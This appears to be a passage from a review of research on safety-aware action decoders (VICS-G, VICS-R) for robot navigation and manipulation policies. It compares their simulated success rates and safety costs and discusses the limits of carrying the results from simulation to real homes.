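Nguyen and colleagues tested the stand-in for Z by running VICS-G with and without it, leaving everything else unchanged. With the stand-in, violations fell in five of the six settings and the average cost fell in four. All the 95% intervals for these changes include zero, so the stand-in may have had no effect on safety.

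On ObjectNav with the base policy, the term lowered success by 3 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 6. Average cost rose by 0.91, though its interval includes zero. VICS-G also achieved its largest cost reduction, 57.5%, in this setting. Together, these results suggest that without the term, the decoder would have reduced the cost by about 69% and finished about as many tasks as the policy alone.

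The benefit of VICS-G therefore seems to come mainly from noticing failures and not repeating them. Results from a much simpler decoder, which switches to a different type of action after an ineffective one and otherwise follows the policy, support this reading. In a later set of Fetch runs, its average cost was 3.06, compared with 3.15 for VICS-G and 3.63 for the policy alone. When the researchers randomly varied how far each movement carried the robot, typically by about 10%, the simple decoder lost most of its advantage over the policy. Its cost was 4.27, compared with 4.03 for VICS-G and 4.33 for the policy.

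They also tried giving VICS-G the distance the robot had actually moved. Under the disturbances, this lowered its average cost by a further 9.7%, but the interval again includes zero. Without disturbances, the cost was higher with the extra information.

### Simulating a few futures

The variant VICS-R simulates the outcomes of possible actions at most once per run. During the first 16 steps, if the gate has accepted an action and the robot has not yet incurred any cost, VICS-R compares that action with up to two alternatives. It simulates four continuations of each action to the end of the run, with VICS-G in control, and picks the action that most often leads to completion at zero cost. This partly repairs the gate's weakness, since it rechecks an action that the gate has accepted. The simulations also use the same decoder that will control the robot afterwards.

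The researchers tested VICS-R with the safety-trained policy on 172 Fetch tasks, in a simulator modified so that it could return to an earlier state. "Safe success" means completing the task at zero cost.

| Decoder | Success | Safe success | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 56.98% | 28.49% | 4.05 |
| RCD | 40.12% | 28.49% | 1.44 |
| VICS-G | 58.72% | 27.91% | 3.23 |
| VICS-R | 58.72% | 30.23% | 3.12 |

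Safe success rose from 27.91% to 30.23%, a net gain of four tasks. The reported p-value of 0.344 corresponds to seven tasks gained and three lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

With only four continuations, an action that leaves a 28% chance of safe success will fail in all four about 27% of the time and look like a dead end. Nguyen and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number of simulations. For three candidates, where the weakest viable one succeeds a quarter of the time and the best scores twice as high as the runner-up, the formula gives about 1,500 continuations per candidate to pick the best with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice because the formula is conservative. *ForkCast* (2026) uses a learned model to predict where each candidate action will lead instead of simulating whole runs, but it ranks the candidates by task progress, not safety.

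VICS-G lowered the average cost without increasing the number of tasks completed at zero cost. RCD completed 29 fewer tasks than the policy alone but just as many at zero cost, so the net drop was entirely in tasks completed with some safety cost. An owner who would rather go without the mug than have the table scratched would not consider that a loss. In the later Fetch runs without disturbances, however, RCD's safe success rate was lower than the policy's (25.6% versus 30.8%).

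Success rates can hide a lot of unsafe behaviour elsewhere too. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) examined 15 policies that completed more than 90% of their simulated tabletop tasks and found safety violations in 18% to 28% of their runs.

### From the simulator to a house

VICS-G's results all come from simulation, and the method does not certify that an action is safe. Zhang and colleagues ran their safety-trained policy, without VICS-G, on a physical two-armed robot for a PickUp task, and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation.

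The simulator also gives the decoder a report of each collision, the safety cost, the visible objects and the distance to the target, all of which a real robot would have to work out for itself. VICS-G treats an unreported event as one that did not happen. If a robot in a real house knocked over a glass without detecting it, the gate would stay closed and the robot could make the same move again.
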